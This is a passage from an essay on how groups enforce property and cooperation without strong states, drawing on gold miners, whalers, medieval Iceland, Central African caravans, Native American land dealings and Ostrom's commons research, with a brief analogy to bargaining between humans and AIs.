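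Umbeck argues that negotiating and enforcing rights takes effort, so miners did it only when crowding had made the land valuable enough. He explains majority voting by the threat of force. If miners are about equally skilled with guns, the larger side would win a fight, and a vote gives the same result without one. On one river bar, newcomers who had come to outnumber the holders of large claims called a meeting and voted to cut the claims to forty feet, and the holders had to accept it.

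He later extended the argument to the size of claims, as McDowell reports in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (2012). A miner could spend an hour digging or fighting for more land, and would stop fighting when the extra land was worth less than the lost digging. Equal miners could foresee the outcome, so they wrote it into the rules instead of fighting.

The economists Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson object that Americans almost never fought each other over claims. This is weak evidence against Umbeck's theory, which predicts that miners won't fight if they can foresee the result. McDowell makes the better objection that once men have guns, a miner who fights may lose his life rather than an hour's digging, and the calculation that was supposed to determine the size of a claim no longer works.

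Zerbe and Anderson think that shared American ideas about fairness and majority rule gave the California miners a focal point. But McDowell finds similar claims in recent gold rushes in Brazil and Benin, among miners who had probably never heard of the Californian rules. These claims are also small and last only while the holder works them. She attributes the pattern to gold near the surface, where anyone with simple tools can dig and nobody can keep the crowds out.

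Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law?*, argue that the rules for mining claims dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of holders, and that the result was constant insecurity and litigation. In *Gold Rush Legacy* (2012), they examine 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them limited the size of claims and 42 required holders to work them, but only 24 specified how to settle disputes. Most miners were searching for a few very rich spots and soon moved on, so the rules had to govern how claims changed hands. Taking over an abandoned claim was legal, and it was the most common way to get a claim.

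The camps therefore had a narrow property regime. It protected a man's use of a small patch while he was digging there, but gave him little he could hold as savings.

Breaches were easy to see because the miners worked side by side. McDowell's *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* suggests that the holders were mainly the ones who punished them. Others left a claim alone because they expected its owner to defend it, much like the owner in the hawk-dove game, and the parties accepted arbitrators' decisions without anyone having to enforce them. According to the anthropologist David Cleary, bystanders also helped punish breaches in the Brazilian camps of the 1980s. If someone seized a claim by force, labourers wouldn't work for him, stores would refuse him credit and neighbours wouldn't lend him fuel.

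Few of the first Californian mining codes survive. Many camps never wrote theirs down, and fires destroyed most of the rest. About two thirds of the codes that Umbeck used date from after the gold rush.

### Who owned a harpooned whale

In the mid-nineteenth century a single whale could be worth $2,000 to $3,000, when an average American family earned perhaps $700 a year. Ownership was often unclear, since one ship might harpoon a whale that broke free and another might kill it days later, far from any court. *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (Ellickson, 1989) describes three kinds of rule that whalers developed for such cases.

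| Rule | Who owned the whale | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-fish | The ship whose line was attached to it | Greenland, where whalers hunted right whales |
| Iron-holds-the-whale | The first ship to harpoon it, if it kept up the chase | Many grounds where sperm whales predominated |
| Split ownership | The first attacker and the final taker shared it | The Galápagos and the New England coast |

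Right whales are slow and fairly docile, so a line usually held, and the fast-fish rule rewarded the crew that had done the hardest part. The rule was also easy to apply, since a whale was either on a line or not. Sperm whales swim faster, dive deeper and fight back, and a crew might have to cut the line to save its boat. Under the fast-fish rule, that crew would have lost the whale to any ship waiting nearby.

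Sperm whales travel in schools, and the best way to hunt a school was to harpoon as many whales as possible, attach floats to tire them and come back later. This makes sense only if a harpoon without a line still gives the whaler a claim to the whale. In the Galápagos, a ship that had attached a float shared the whale equally with the ship that finally caught it. On Cape Cod, whalers shot fast-swimming finbacks with explosive lances. The dead whales sank and washed ashore days later, and the finder received a small reward for reporting one.

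The rules depended on the hunting ground rather than strictly on the species. Ellickson suggests that whalers found it simplest to use the rule that suited the most valuable whale in the area. His general hypothesis is that close-knit groups tend to develop rules that maximise their members' total wealth, counting both the cost of disputes and the gains lost through bad incentives. Whalers never adopted the even simpler rule that whoever holds the whale owns it, which would have let a ship with a stronger line pull a whale away from the crew that caught it, as in the jungle model.

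Whalers kept up with news of one another even though their ships were widely scattered. Ships that met at sea often stopped for a *gam*, a visit of several hours in which the officers exchanged letters and news. In 1857, half of all American whaling ships came from one port, New Bedford, so a captain who took another man's whale could expect people at home to hear about it. Ellickson infers that this kind of gossip kept captains to the rules, but his article gives no example of whalers punishing a captain.

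Ellickson calls the evidence for the whalers' rules fragmentary. It comes from sailors' journals, histories, Herman Melville's novel *Moby-Dick* and, above all, about a dozen British and American court cases. Judges usually accepted whatever custom the whalers proved. In one case, both sides agreed that the iron-holds-the-whale rule had applied throughout the Nantucket and New Bedford fishery for as long as anyone could remember, a claim Ellickson finds highly doubtful. Once a judge had accepted such a statement, later lawyers could cite it as fact. Some of the rules' neatness may therefore come from the courts, as the title of a later article on Ellickson's whalers, *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (2013), suggests.

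All five reported American cases about whales taken at sea came from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, and in two of them both ships came from New Bedford. Nearly all the cases concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862, when American whaling had begun to decline. Ellickson suggests that captains who expected to leave the business soon had less reason to cooperate, as the models of repeated dealing predict.

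The rules also did nothing for anyone outside the industry. They helped whalers kill whales efficiently, and the whalers emptied one hunting ground after another. Ellickson suggests that this may even have suited the New Englanders, who had reason to take the whales before competitors from other ports arrived.

### What the cases have in common

Repeated contact, easily obtained information, similar strength and a group worth staying in all appear in these cases, though to different degrees. Maghribi traders and New England captains dealt with the same people for years. Gold miners didn't, since many moved on after a few days or weeks. Their claims held more because the miners were similar in strength and could usually dig elsewhere. This suggests that a simple property regime can survive without long relationships. Agreements between merchants and distant agents needed more of these conditions,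 because an agent could cheat unseen.

Miners, merchants and whalers could all learn who had cheated with little extra effort. Miners could watch each other, merchants were already writing letters about prices, and whalers stopped to talk because they were lonely and wanted their mail. All three groups also needed to agree on what counted as cheating. *Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) reinterprets the miners, the medieval merchants and medieval Iceland as cases where legal institutions helped many separate people punish the same conduct.

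Expulsion hurt because the group had something that outsiders couldn't easily get. A trading agent without a good reputation had no goods to sell, and a merchant barred from Champagne lost access to the best market in Europe.

Similar strength is the hardest condition to test, because it held in most of these dealings. Where it didn't hold, the stronger side often excluded the weaker. American miners seldom took claims from each other by force, but together they drove Native Americans, Spanish speakers and Chinese miners out of the diggings, and individual Americans stole claims from members of these groups. McDowell reports that ethnic groups elsewhere often shut each other out of gold rushes too. The excluded miners had worked their claims like everyone else, so their exclusion fits Umbeck's view of a vote as a count of guns better than it fits a general sense of fairness. In Brazil, landowners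 with enough gunmen sometimes closed their land to independent miners, and Cleary found that these diggings were the most violent.

### Gaps in the record

The four cases became famous because they seemed to work. A group of merchants that fell apart after a few thefts would have left few letters, and a mining camp that broke up in a fight might never have written a code. Nobody knows how many such failures there were, so these cases can show that this kind of order is possible but not how likely it is.

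When everyone in a group keeps its rules, there are no punishments to record, so a fully effective threat is hard to distinguish from no threat. Edwards and Ogilvie accused Greif of exploiting this by treating a lack of evidence for an institution as a sign of its success. Greif denies this. He says that a model that reproduces the behaviour isn't enough to explain it, and he tests his account against the merchants' letters. The problem is worse for the whalers, because the best evidence of their rules comes from lawsuits, which were brought when informal settlement had failed.

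A state was also within reach in every case. The Maghribi traders had Jewish and Muslim courts, the merchants in Champagne had the count's, and whalers could sue when they got home. The miners went longest without courts, but from 1851 Californian law required judges to decide mining cases by the customs of the camp. People who rarely go to court may still behave better because courts are available, and no document can show how they would have behaved without them.

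A nearby state does not guarantee order either. In the 1850s and 1860s, Californians fought a series of squatter wars over land whose ownership was extremely uncertain. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, notes that they could have made enforceable contracts to limit the damage, but rarely did.

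## The historical record of unequal parties

Most of the miners, merchants and whalers who followed their own rules dealt with people about as strong as themselves. In other historical cases, one side was much stronger or became so. This happened within a single society in medieval Iceland, and between peoples with no common authority above them in Africa, North America, India and Tasmania.

### Medieval Iceland

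Iceland's settlers founded a national assembly in about 930. It made laws and its courts judged cases, but the country had no king, army or police. Gogłoza's *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* describes how private people made, judged and enforced the law until the middle of the thirteenth century. Someone who won damages had to collect them himself. If the loser wouldn't pay, the court could make him an outlaw, whom anyone could kill and nobody could lawfully shelter.

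David Friedman, the advocate of competing protection agencies, explained in a 1979 article how a poor farmer could get a claim enforced against a powerful man. A claim for damages belonged to the victim, who could sell it or give it to someone strong enough to enforce it. Suppose a claim is worth 100 and costs 30 to pursue. A farmer with a 10% chance of collecting would lose 20 on average. A chieftain with a 90% chance would gain 60 on average, so he might pay the farmer up to 60 for the claim. Even if the farmer gets almost nothing for it, the offender will probably have to pay the 100, which makes robbing weak people less tempting.

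Each farmer had to follow a chieftain, but he could choose which one and could later change, so a chieftain who protected his followers badly risked losing them. A chieftaincy was property that its holder could sell.

All this depends on having several chieftains. If three of them want the farmer's claim, he should get a price close to 60. If only one is left in the district, the price falls towards zero, and if that chieftain is the offender, the claim is worthless. Iceland moved in this direction. By the early thirteenth century a few families held most of the chieftaincies. They then fought each other for control, while the king of Norway recruited some of them as his men. The Icelanders submitted to the king between 1262 and 1264, and two new law-books followed (Sigurðsson, *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*).

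Friedman blamed the breakdown on the concentration of wealth and on the foreign idea of kingship, which led chieftains who had once quarrelled about who owed what to whom to fight over who should rule Iceland. He also thought people exaggerated the violence. He estimated that the rate of killings in the worst fifty years or so was about the same as the United States murder rate when he was writing.

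Another explanation starts with the tithe, Iceland's first real tax, which the assembly adopted in 1096–97. Many churches stood on chieftains' farms, and the owner of a church kept part of its tithe. Farmers had to pay whether or not they followed the chieftain who received the money, so he could neglect them and still grow richer. This explanation suits defenders of private law because the cause is a tax, but the chieftains dominated the assembly that adopted it. They had voted themselves an income, much as Cowen feared a cartel of protection agencies would.

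Some scholars doubt that there was a collapse. The article *The Age of the Sturlungs* (2011) criticises a famous book of the same title for treating these decades as a separate age of national ruin, and finds more continuity than change. The historians cited by Iceland Review call "civil wars" an overstatement and note that power was concentrating elsewhere in Europe too. *Institutional evolution in the Icelandic Commonwealth* (Solvason, 1993) also finds the usual story of the decline problematic.

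Even so, selling a claim protected a farmer only while strong men competed to buy it. Nothing stopped those men from buying each other out, though it took them about three centuries.

### Villagers and caravans in Central Africa

In the later nineteenth century, caravans from the Angolan coast visited inland villages to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studied their dealings using the reports of about 20 European travellers. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. Caravans brought all the guns that reached the region and sold few of them to villagers. Most villages had no defences, so a caravan could rob one and escape to the coast.

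Merchants can punish a prince who robs them by staying away, because they can move and he can't. A boycott would not have helped villages in Central Africa, where the stronger party was the one that moved. A village could refuse to trade with a caravan that had robbed it, but it couldn't stop the caravan from coming back to rob it again.

The villagers' first defence was to own little. Suppose a caravan earns 4 by staying at home. If a village keeps a large stock of goods, robbing it yields 10 and trading with it yields 6, so the caravan robs. If the village keeps only what it needs to live on, robbing it yields 2, so the caravan stays at home and the village is safe but has nobody to trade with.

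Credit let the villagers trade without building up a stock. The caravan paid first in cloth, gin or tobacco, and the villagers then collected the ivory or rubber. The caravan could not steal goods that had yet to be collected, and by the time it returned, the villagers had used up most of what it had paid them. If the trade still brings the caravan 6, but only after a wait, then with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 5.4, which is more than the caravan would get by staying at home or robbing a poor village. Any caravan with a discount factor above two thirds would make the deal.

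Credit also gave the caravan a reason to keep the villagers alive and free, because villagers it killed or sold on the coast could not collect the rubber they owed. For the same reason, a trader had reason to want other caravans to leave his debtors alone. The villagers stretched out repayment over months or even years, which kept the trader interested in their welfare.

Leeson's evidence that creditors defended their debtors is thin. His example is an attack on three caravans from Garanganze, which chiefs and traders in Bihe instigated to avenge their own losses because they thought Garanganze's ruler had cheated them. His model also leaves out the work of collecting the ivory, so villagers in the model always prefer to repay. If that work is hard, a village might do better to default, because the poverty that protected it from robbery also made it harder to threaten over a debt.

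Traders could still threaten to take people. When one chief couldn't pay, a trader seized ten men and ten goats. Elsewhere, in West Africa, lenders often held people as security, according to *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions* (2009). So credit protected a debtor's freedom only as long as he could pay.

Leaving goods uncollected in the forest gave villages even less protection where the caravans wanted slaves, because a village couldn't do the same with its people. Whatley and Gillezeau estimate that slavers shipped 10.1 million people from the coasts of West and West Central Africa between 1701 and 1850. Travellers rarely mention credit to villagers in the first half of the nineteenth century but often mention it in the second, after Portugal had banned the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and traders had turned to ivory, wax and rubber. This fits the theory, but it isn't strong proof. Ivory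 and rubber take months to gather, and villagers might have wanted payment in advance even if nobody had threatened them.

Villages that held their wealth in livestock and slaves couldn't keep their stocks low. If robbing such a village yields 5, a patient caravan with a discount factor of 0.95 prefers to trade, because trading is worth 5.7 to it. A caravan with a factor of 0.8 would get only 4.8 from trading, so it robs the village. These villages demanded tribute before they would trade. The patient caravan could pay up to 0.7 before robbery became the better choice, and the tribute helped to cover what impatient caravans stole. Competition between caravans also helped the villages. One traveller complained that villagers who already had plenty of cloth were asking more than he could afford.

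### Raid or trade in North America

Anderson and McChesney (1994) argue in *Raid or Trade?* that white settlers and Native Americans sometimes fought over land and sometimes negotiated because each side compared what it would get from fighting with what it would get from negotiating. As in Salib and Goldstein's imagined war between humans and AIs, both sides can gain by settling, but the terms favour whichever side is more likely to win.

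Suppose some land is worth 100 to either side, a war would cost each of them 20, and the settlers have a 90% chance of winning. The settlers can expect a net gain of 70 from a war, so they will pay at most 30 for the land. The tribe can expect to lose 10 by fighting, so it may accept almost nothing. The land still changes hands peacefully, but at a low price.

War becomes more likely if the people who want it don't pay for it. Suppose negotiating a sale costs the settlers 15. If they would bear the costs of a war themselves, they will still offer up to 15 for the land. If an army would do the fighting at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere, the settlers expect 90 from a war but only 85 from a sale even if the tribe asks for nothing, so they call for the army.

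The record roughly fits. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the article, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, and warfare became dominant as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change at about 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the Civil War, battles increased sharply and treaties stopped, and Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame on the standing army that replaced local militias, because it let settlers pass the cost of fighting on to others and gave officers a career interest in war.

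But other things changed at the same time. Many western tribes were nomadic and had no leader who could bind the whole tribe, which made agreements harder to reach. The army also shrank for about a decade after 1867, while the wars continued.

A better test comes from Acadia, on the Bay of Fundy in what is now Canada. *Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) reports that French settlers and the Mi'kmaq lived there side by side for more than a century without violence. No government was willing to fight for the settlers. Both communities also made decisions by consensus, so a few people who wanted a war couldn't impose one on everyone else. In Quebec, by contrast, France sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and the soldiers campaigned against the Mohawks. The peace in Acadia lasted until 1755, when British forces deported most of the French settlers.

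### What a peaceful sale was worth

Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, thinks the United States' long run of treaties with Native Americans mostly shows that buying land was cheaper than fighting for it, rather than that the government respected their property. One in twelve of Plymouth Colony's men had died in King Philip's War of 1676. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that a war could win nothing but land, and that "this can be had by purchase at less expense". Kades rejects a simple choice between raid and trade, because officials mixed payment with bluff, bribery and threats.

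The US government also kept the price of Native American land down by preventing competition. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire land from Native Americans, so settlers and land companies couldn't bid against each other. The tribes had only one buyer, just as an Icelandic farmer had no choice of chieftain once only one was left in his district. Disease weakened the tribes further, as did settlers who killed off the game they lived on. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) concludes from the treaties that the government used its military strength to pay less.

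In *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) model settlers who first choose how much violence to use to lower the price of Native land, and only then make an offer. Outright seizure is less likely if the Native people depend heavily on the settlers' economy, but only because the settlers can then buy them out for less, not because the Native people are useful to them.

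Tribes around the Great Lakes had once been useful to French fur traders, who needed skilled trappers, whereas British farmers wanted the forest cleared. Kades draws here on the historian Richard White, who describes a "middle ground" in which the tribes and the early colonisers accommodated each other because neither could get its way by force. This middle ground disappeared once the tribes could no longer make the newcomers bargain.

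### The Cherokee removal

The Cherokees had treaties with the United States that guaranteed their remaining land. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, and many of them farmed much as their white neighbours did. Georgia still wanted the land, and in 1830 its governor declared that treaties were "expedients" for getting savage peoples to give up, without bloodshed, what civilised peoples had a right to.

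The Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson's government did nothing to enforce the ruling. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up the land. Soldiers drove out most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838, and thousands died.

Assadi thinks the removal was a mistake even on selfish grounds. Thomas Jefferson had wanted the tribes to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. According to Assadi, Jackson abandoned this policy because he was racist and lacked the police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, and the later wars were worse.

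An essay from the Hoover Institution supports parts of this. It describes a federal government whose policies failed because settlers ignored them, and it quotes the army scout Bill Cody, who blamed every outbreak he had known on broken promises and treaties. But a seizure can benefit the people who push for it even if it leaves their country worse off. Georgians got the land, while soldiers, taxpayers and settlers further west bore the burden of the later wars.

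The case also counts against the precedent argument that fear of being next restrains the strong. Georgia distributed the Cherokees' land to white citizens by lottery, and the winners had little reason to fear for their own titles because the state had chosen its victims by race. The precedent did frighten other tribes, but they were too weak to stop the seizure. The Cherokees lost their land despite having treaties under American law and a Supreme Court ruling, which is evidence against Assadi's hope that sharing a legal system with the strong will protect the weak.

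### India and Tasmania

Assadi's example of restraint is British India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Princes ruled about two fifths of the subcontinent under British supervision, but the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states in the decade before 1857, some of them because the ruler had died without a natural heir. During the great rebellion of 1857, many princes helped the British or stayed out, and the Crown afterwards promised to respect their territories. The princes had proved useful, and they governed large areas at little cost to Britain. Elsewhere in India, the British raised much of their revenue by taxing land, so they needed farmers to stay and work it.

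In Tasmania, the colonists wanted pasture for sheep and had little use for anything the inhabitants could supply. Assadi calls this the most plausible case of total expropriation that was clearly rational for those who carried it out. He says the Tasmanians had lost almost all their technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia, they had no authorities with whom the colonists could negotiate, and the survivors of a brief war gradually died out.

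Negotiation between the British and the Aboriginal Tasmanians was possible, but the Tasmanians had no way to hold the British to the result. In the early 1830s, after years of fighting, a colonial agent named George Augustus Robinson travelled among the remaining bands and persuaded many of them to come in. About 200 people went to Flinders Island, where disease killed most of them. In 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement and had kept their side of it. Only 47 remained in 1847, but descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today.

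Assadi infers that the strong take more when the gap in sophistication is wider. India and Tasmania fit that pattern, but they also differed enormously in population and in what the British wanted from them. The Cherokees had done more than most tribes to narrow the gap, but the United States still forced them off their land.

### What the strong wanted

How the weaker side fared seems to have depended more on what the stronger side wanted than on how much stronger it was. Caravan traders wanted rubber, French traders wanted furs, and the British in India wanted taxes and loyal princes. To provide these, the weaker side had to be alive and in place. Settlers in Georgia and Tasmania wanted the land itself, and its owners were in the way. Being useful did not protect the weaker side if the stronger side could get what it wanted by force, as the slave trade shows. That usefulness could also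 end when farmers replaced fur traders.

Rivalry among the strong helped the weak get better terms. It helped most when the weak could also move, as Icelandic farmers could by changing chieftains. Villagers and tribes couldn't move without leaving their land behind. Rivalry was also fragile because the strong gained by ending it, either by buying up chieftaincies or by making one government the only lawful buyer of land.

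In all these cases, both sides were human. The weaker side could learn to use the stronger side's guns, read its laws and marry into its families, and it could usually inflict substantial losses in a war. As late as 1876, the Sioux and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn. In the models, a stronger agent takes more when it loses less by taking. Every colonial power lost something by taking, though the losses were close to nothing in Tasmania, where a few thousand people faced an empire that needed nothing from them.

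## Field studies of shared resources

Georgia could survey the Cherokees' land and distribute it by lottery because land stays in one place and has boundaries. Many valuable resources are harder to divide. A *common-pool resource* is hard to keep users out of, and each user leaves less for the rest. In *Reformulating the commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom gives groundwater, forests, grazing land and mainframe computers as examples.

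A rule against taking other people's holdings does little to protect a fishery. A fish belongs to nobody until someone catches it, so a fisher who empties the bay has robbed no one. Suppose a fish left in the water today becomes two by next year. If ten boats work the bay, a fisher who leaves it can expect to catch only a fifth of a fish in return, so he catches it now. The other fishers reason the same way, and soon no fish are left.

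Until the 1980s, many scholars thought that users could escape this trap only through government control or private ownership. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University tested this view by collecting case studies from around the world and coding each one for the resource, the users, their rules and the results. They first looked for specific rules that the successful groups shared, but found none. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) therefore proposed eight broader features, which she called design principles. She also studied groups that had failed, whereas the famous cases of merchants and miners are mostly successes.

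### The fishing lottery at Alanya

One of her examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which Berkes (1986) had described in *Local Level Management and the Commons Problem*. About 100 people fished there from small boats. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative began experimenting with a lottery, and after more than ten years of trial and error it worked as follows.

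Each September, the fishers list everyone with a licence and every usable site, spaced so that a net at one site doesn't block the fish heading for the next. They draw lots for their starting sites. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day after that, because the fish reverse direction. This gives every boat the same chance at the best sites. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, there were 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983. Those who drew no site rested, mended nets or fished with longlines until their turn came.

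Nobody has to pay a guard, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early and catch any intruder himself. He may defend the site by force, and the others will back him because they want the same protection on their own good days. Ostrom reports few breaches, which the fishers dealt with easily at the coffeehouse. SES Library lists harsher penalties, including threats of violence and exclusion from later lotteries.

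Suppose the best site yields 10 and the worst yields 1, and two boats at the same site split the catch and each lose 5 in damaged nets. A boat assigned to the worst site gets 1 by staying and nothing by intruding on the best site, so it stays. Kaivanto (2018) models such lotteries as a *correlated equilibrium*, in which everyone follows a shared random signal because nobody gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. This arrangement resembles Myerson's claiming game, except that the players take turns being the owner.

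A boat strong enough to chase others away would get 10 by intruding, and only the rest of the fleet could stop it. The rotation gives the other boats a reason to do so, because every boat has good days to protect. The victims are therefore not a fixed group that the others could safely abandon.

It is unclear how long the lottery lasted, because SES Library's contributors found no later study of it.

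### Eight principles and the reasons for them

Ostrom assumed that people make mistakes, adopt norms, and will often cooperate if they expect others to. Her principles describe conditions in which people can reasonably expect others to cooperate.

1. *Clear boundaries.* Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise, the fish that one user leaves behind go to newcomers.
2. *Rules that fit local conditions and match benefits to contributions.* People ignore rules that make no sense where they live. They are also more willing to do their share of the work if they get a fair return. On one canal in the Andes, each farmer does maintenance in proportion to the land he irrigates.
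3. *A say in the rules.* Users see at first hand when conditions change, so they can adjust the rules cheaply.
4. *Monitors who are users or answer to them.* Monitoring exposes cheats and reassures everyone else. Monitors who gain nothing from a healthy resource may not bother.
5. *Graduated sanctions.* A small penalty for a first or minor offence keeps the offender in the group, while larger ones deter persistent cheating.
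6. *Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes.* Users of a limited resource will inevitably quarrel, and an unresolved quarrel can end their cooperation.
7. *A government that lets users make their own rules.* Officials may otherwise impose rules that don't fit and that they can't enforce. When governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised village forests, they hired too few foresters and paid them so little that many took bribes. Forests that villagers had used with restraint became open to anyone.
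8. *Nested layers.* In a large system, small groups manage their own part and a wider body handles the effects they have on each other. Farmers on one branch of a canal can share out its water, for example, but they need an agreement with the other branches about how much enters it.

### How well the principles held up

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies. From the more detailed ones they extracted 77 cases, and they recorded whether each case met each principle and whether the users had managed the resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two. Their counts give these success rates:

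| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users have a say in the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
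| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government lets users organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every condition was associated with success, and all the associations except that for nested layers were statistically significant at the 5% level. The presence of monitors who are users or answer to users matched outcomes most consistently, with 35 of the 38 cases either succeeding with such monitors or failing without them. In one Nepali forest, local households hired, paid and supervised two guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no control over them, and people were cutting too much wood by the end of the study.

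Adopting a rule is not enough if nobody enforces it. At Gökova Bay, also in Turkey, fishing cooperatives, officials and academics together created six no-fishing zones in 2010. Ünal and Kizilkaya, in *A Long and Participatory Process towards Successful Fishery Management of Gökova Bay*, report that illegal fishing then increased because nobody was enforcing the zones.

The counts don't prove that the principles cause success. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already deteriorating. Many case studies also don't cover some of the principles, so the row on matching benefits to contributions is based on only 22 cases. All three reviewers worked at Ostrom's university, though they followed each study's conclusions when these differed from their own impressions.

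Success here also means that the resource was well managed, whether or not everyone got a fair share. A fishery could count as a success even if a few families took most of the fish.

### When upstream farmers stop needing downstream ones

Some critics think the principles miss what makes these groups work. Cox and colleagues cite Singleton and Taylor, who argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful groups were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". If they are right, the principles may not help much where one side is no longer vulnerable.

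Irrigation is a good test because farmers along a canal are not in equal positions. Farmers at the head end, near the source, can soak their fields before letting any water through to the tail end. The farmers never change places, unlike the boats at Alanya. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) studied how the two groups decide whether to work on the canal and how bargaining can benefit both.

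Traditional canals in Nepal start at a dam of mud and wood that farmers often have to repair or rebuild. Ostrom explains in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* that the head-end farmers on most of these canals don't have enough labour to do this alone. The farmers meet every year to divide up the work and the water, and those at the tail end have little reason to help dig if no water reaches them. Anderies, Janssen and colleagues later built this mutual dependence into a laboratory game in *Environmental variability and collective action* (2012).

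Suppose there is one farmer at each end. Half the water gives either of them a crop worth 60. If the head-end farmer keeps all of it, his crop is worth only 70, because his fields don't need that much. Rebuilding the dam takes 40 days of work a year, and the two split the work if they share the water. Each day a farmer works subtracts 1 from his gain.

| | Head-end farmer | Tail-end farmer |
|---|---|---|
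| Mud dam, water shared | 60 − 20 = 40 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Mud dam, head-end farmer keeps the water | 70 − 40 = 30 | 0 |
| Permanent dam, water shared | 60 | 60 |
| Permanent dam, head-end farmer keeps the water | 70 | 0 |

The head-end farmer does better by sharing water when the dam is made of mud, but he does better by keeping it if a donor pays for a permanent dam that needs no repairs. The donor has saved the farmers 40 days of work a year, but their crops are now worth 70 instead of 120. The head-end farmer stops sharing once repairs take fewer than 20 days, so a new dam that still needs some repairs can have the same effect.

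The tail-end farmer could offer to buy half the water, which is worth 60 to him and only 10 to his neighbour. But if he pays first, he has to trust his neighbour to let the water through. Hume's two farmers had the same problem with their harvests.

The Nepali data fit this reasoning. Ostrom and her colleagues compared 183 irrigation systems run by farmers with 48 run by government agencies, most of which had modern steel and concrete works. Enough water reached the tail end predictably in 53% of the farmers' systems, compared with 11% of the agency systems. An official at the Ford Foundation, which paid for part of the work, worried that the farmers' systems did better only because they were smaller. The team added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones, and the pattern became stronger.

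Systems with permanent dams performed worse than those without, but systems with fully lined canals performed well, so modern engineering itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Lining a canal stops leaks, so more water reaches the tail end, whereas a permanent dam removes the reason for sending water there.

The comparison is not an experiment, and agencies may have built their systems where farmers already found it hard to cooperate. Agencies also often ignored existing water rights when they built new works, and Ostrom puts most of the blame on this. She thinks a permanent dam need not hurt tail-end farmers if its builders first learn who is entitled to what. She may be right, but tail-end farmers would then rely on their neighbours to respect rights that those neighbours could profit from ignoring.

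This is the closest field evidence on what happens when the strong stop needing the weak. The head-end farmers could have taken the water just as easily before the new dam was built, but afterwards they no longer lost anything by doing so. The farmers at the two ends were neighbours living under the same government, and that wasn't enough to keep the water flowing to the tail end.

The need for members' labour doesn't help people outside the arrangement. At Argali in Nepal, about 155 landowning households rebuild their dam every year and share the water in proportion to their land. But poor and low-caste people find it nearly impossible to get water for the monsoon rice crop, according to the SES Library.

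### Rich and poor users

Inequality of wealth can help a group maintain a shared resource. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group is more likely to provide something that benefits everyone if one member has a very large stake in it. Suppose that cleaning a canal costs 10 and increases the village's harvest by 30, divided in proportion to land. If ten farmers own equal plots, each gains 3 and none will clean it alone. If one farmer owns half the land, he gains 15 and will clean the canal even if nobody helps. *Unequal Irrigators* (Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, 2002) cites historical research on India, China and Japan in which local elites helped to establish irrigation.

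Most field studies they review nevertheless find that inequality does harm. Among ten irrigation groups in Tamil Nadu, for instance, farmers were more likely to form an association where their farms were similar in size. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson reconcile the two findings with a model in which conservation first falls and then rises as inequality grows. Some inequality makes cooperation break down because users with very little at stake won't conserve, no matter what the others do. When inequality is extreme, one user owns so much that he conserves for his own benefit.

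That is good for the resource, but it isn't the restraint that weak agents need from strong ones. The large landowner's neighbours benefit when he cleans the canal because he can't easily clean it for himself alone, but he has no similar reason to leave them water. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that a head-end farmer gets the water first whether he is rich or poor.

Differences in skill can also prevent an agreement. In the Texas shrimp fishery, the only practical limit was the same quota for everyone. If the quota is 30, a fisher who would have caught 100 loses 70, while one who would have caught 30 loses nothing. The best fishers therefore tend to oppose the quota, although everyone might gain from a healthier fishery.

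### The state in the background

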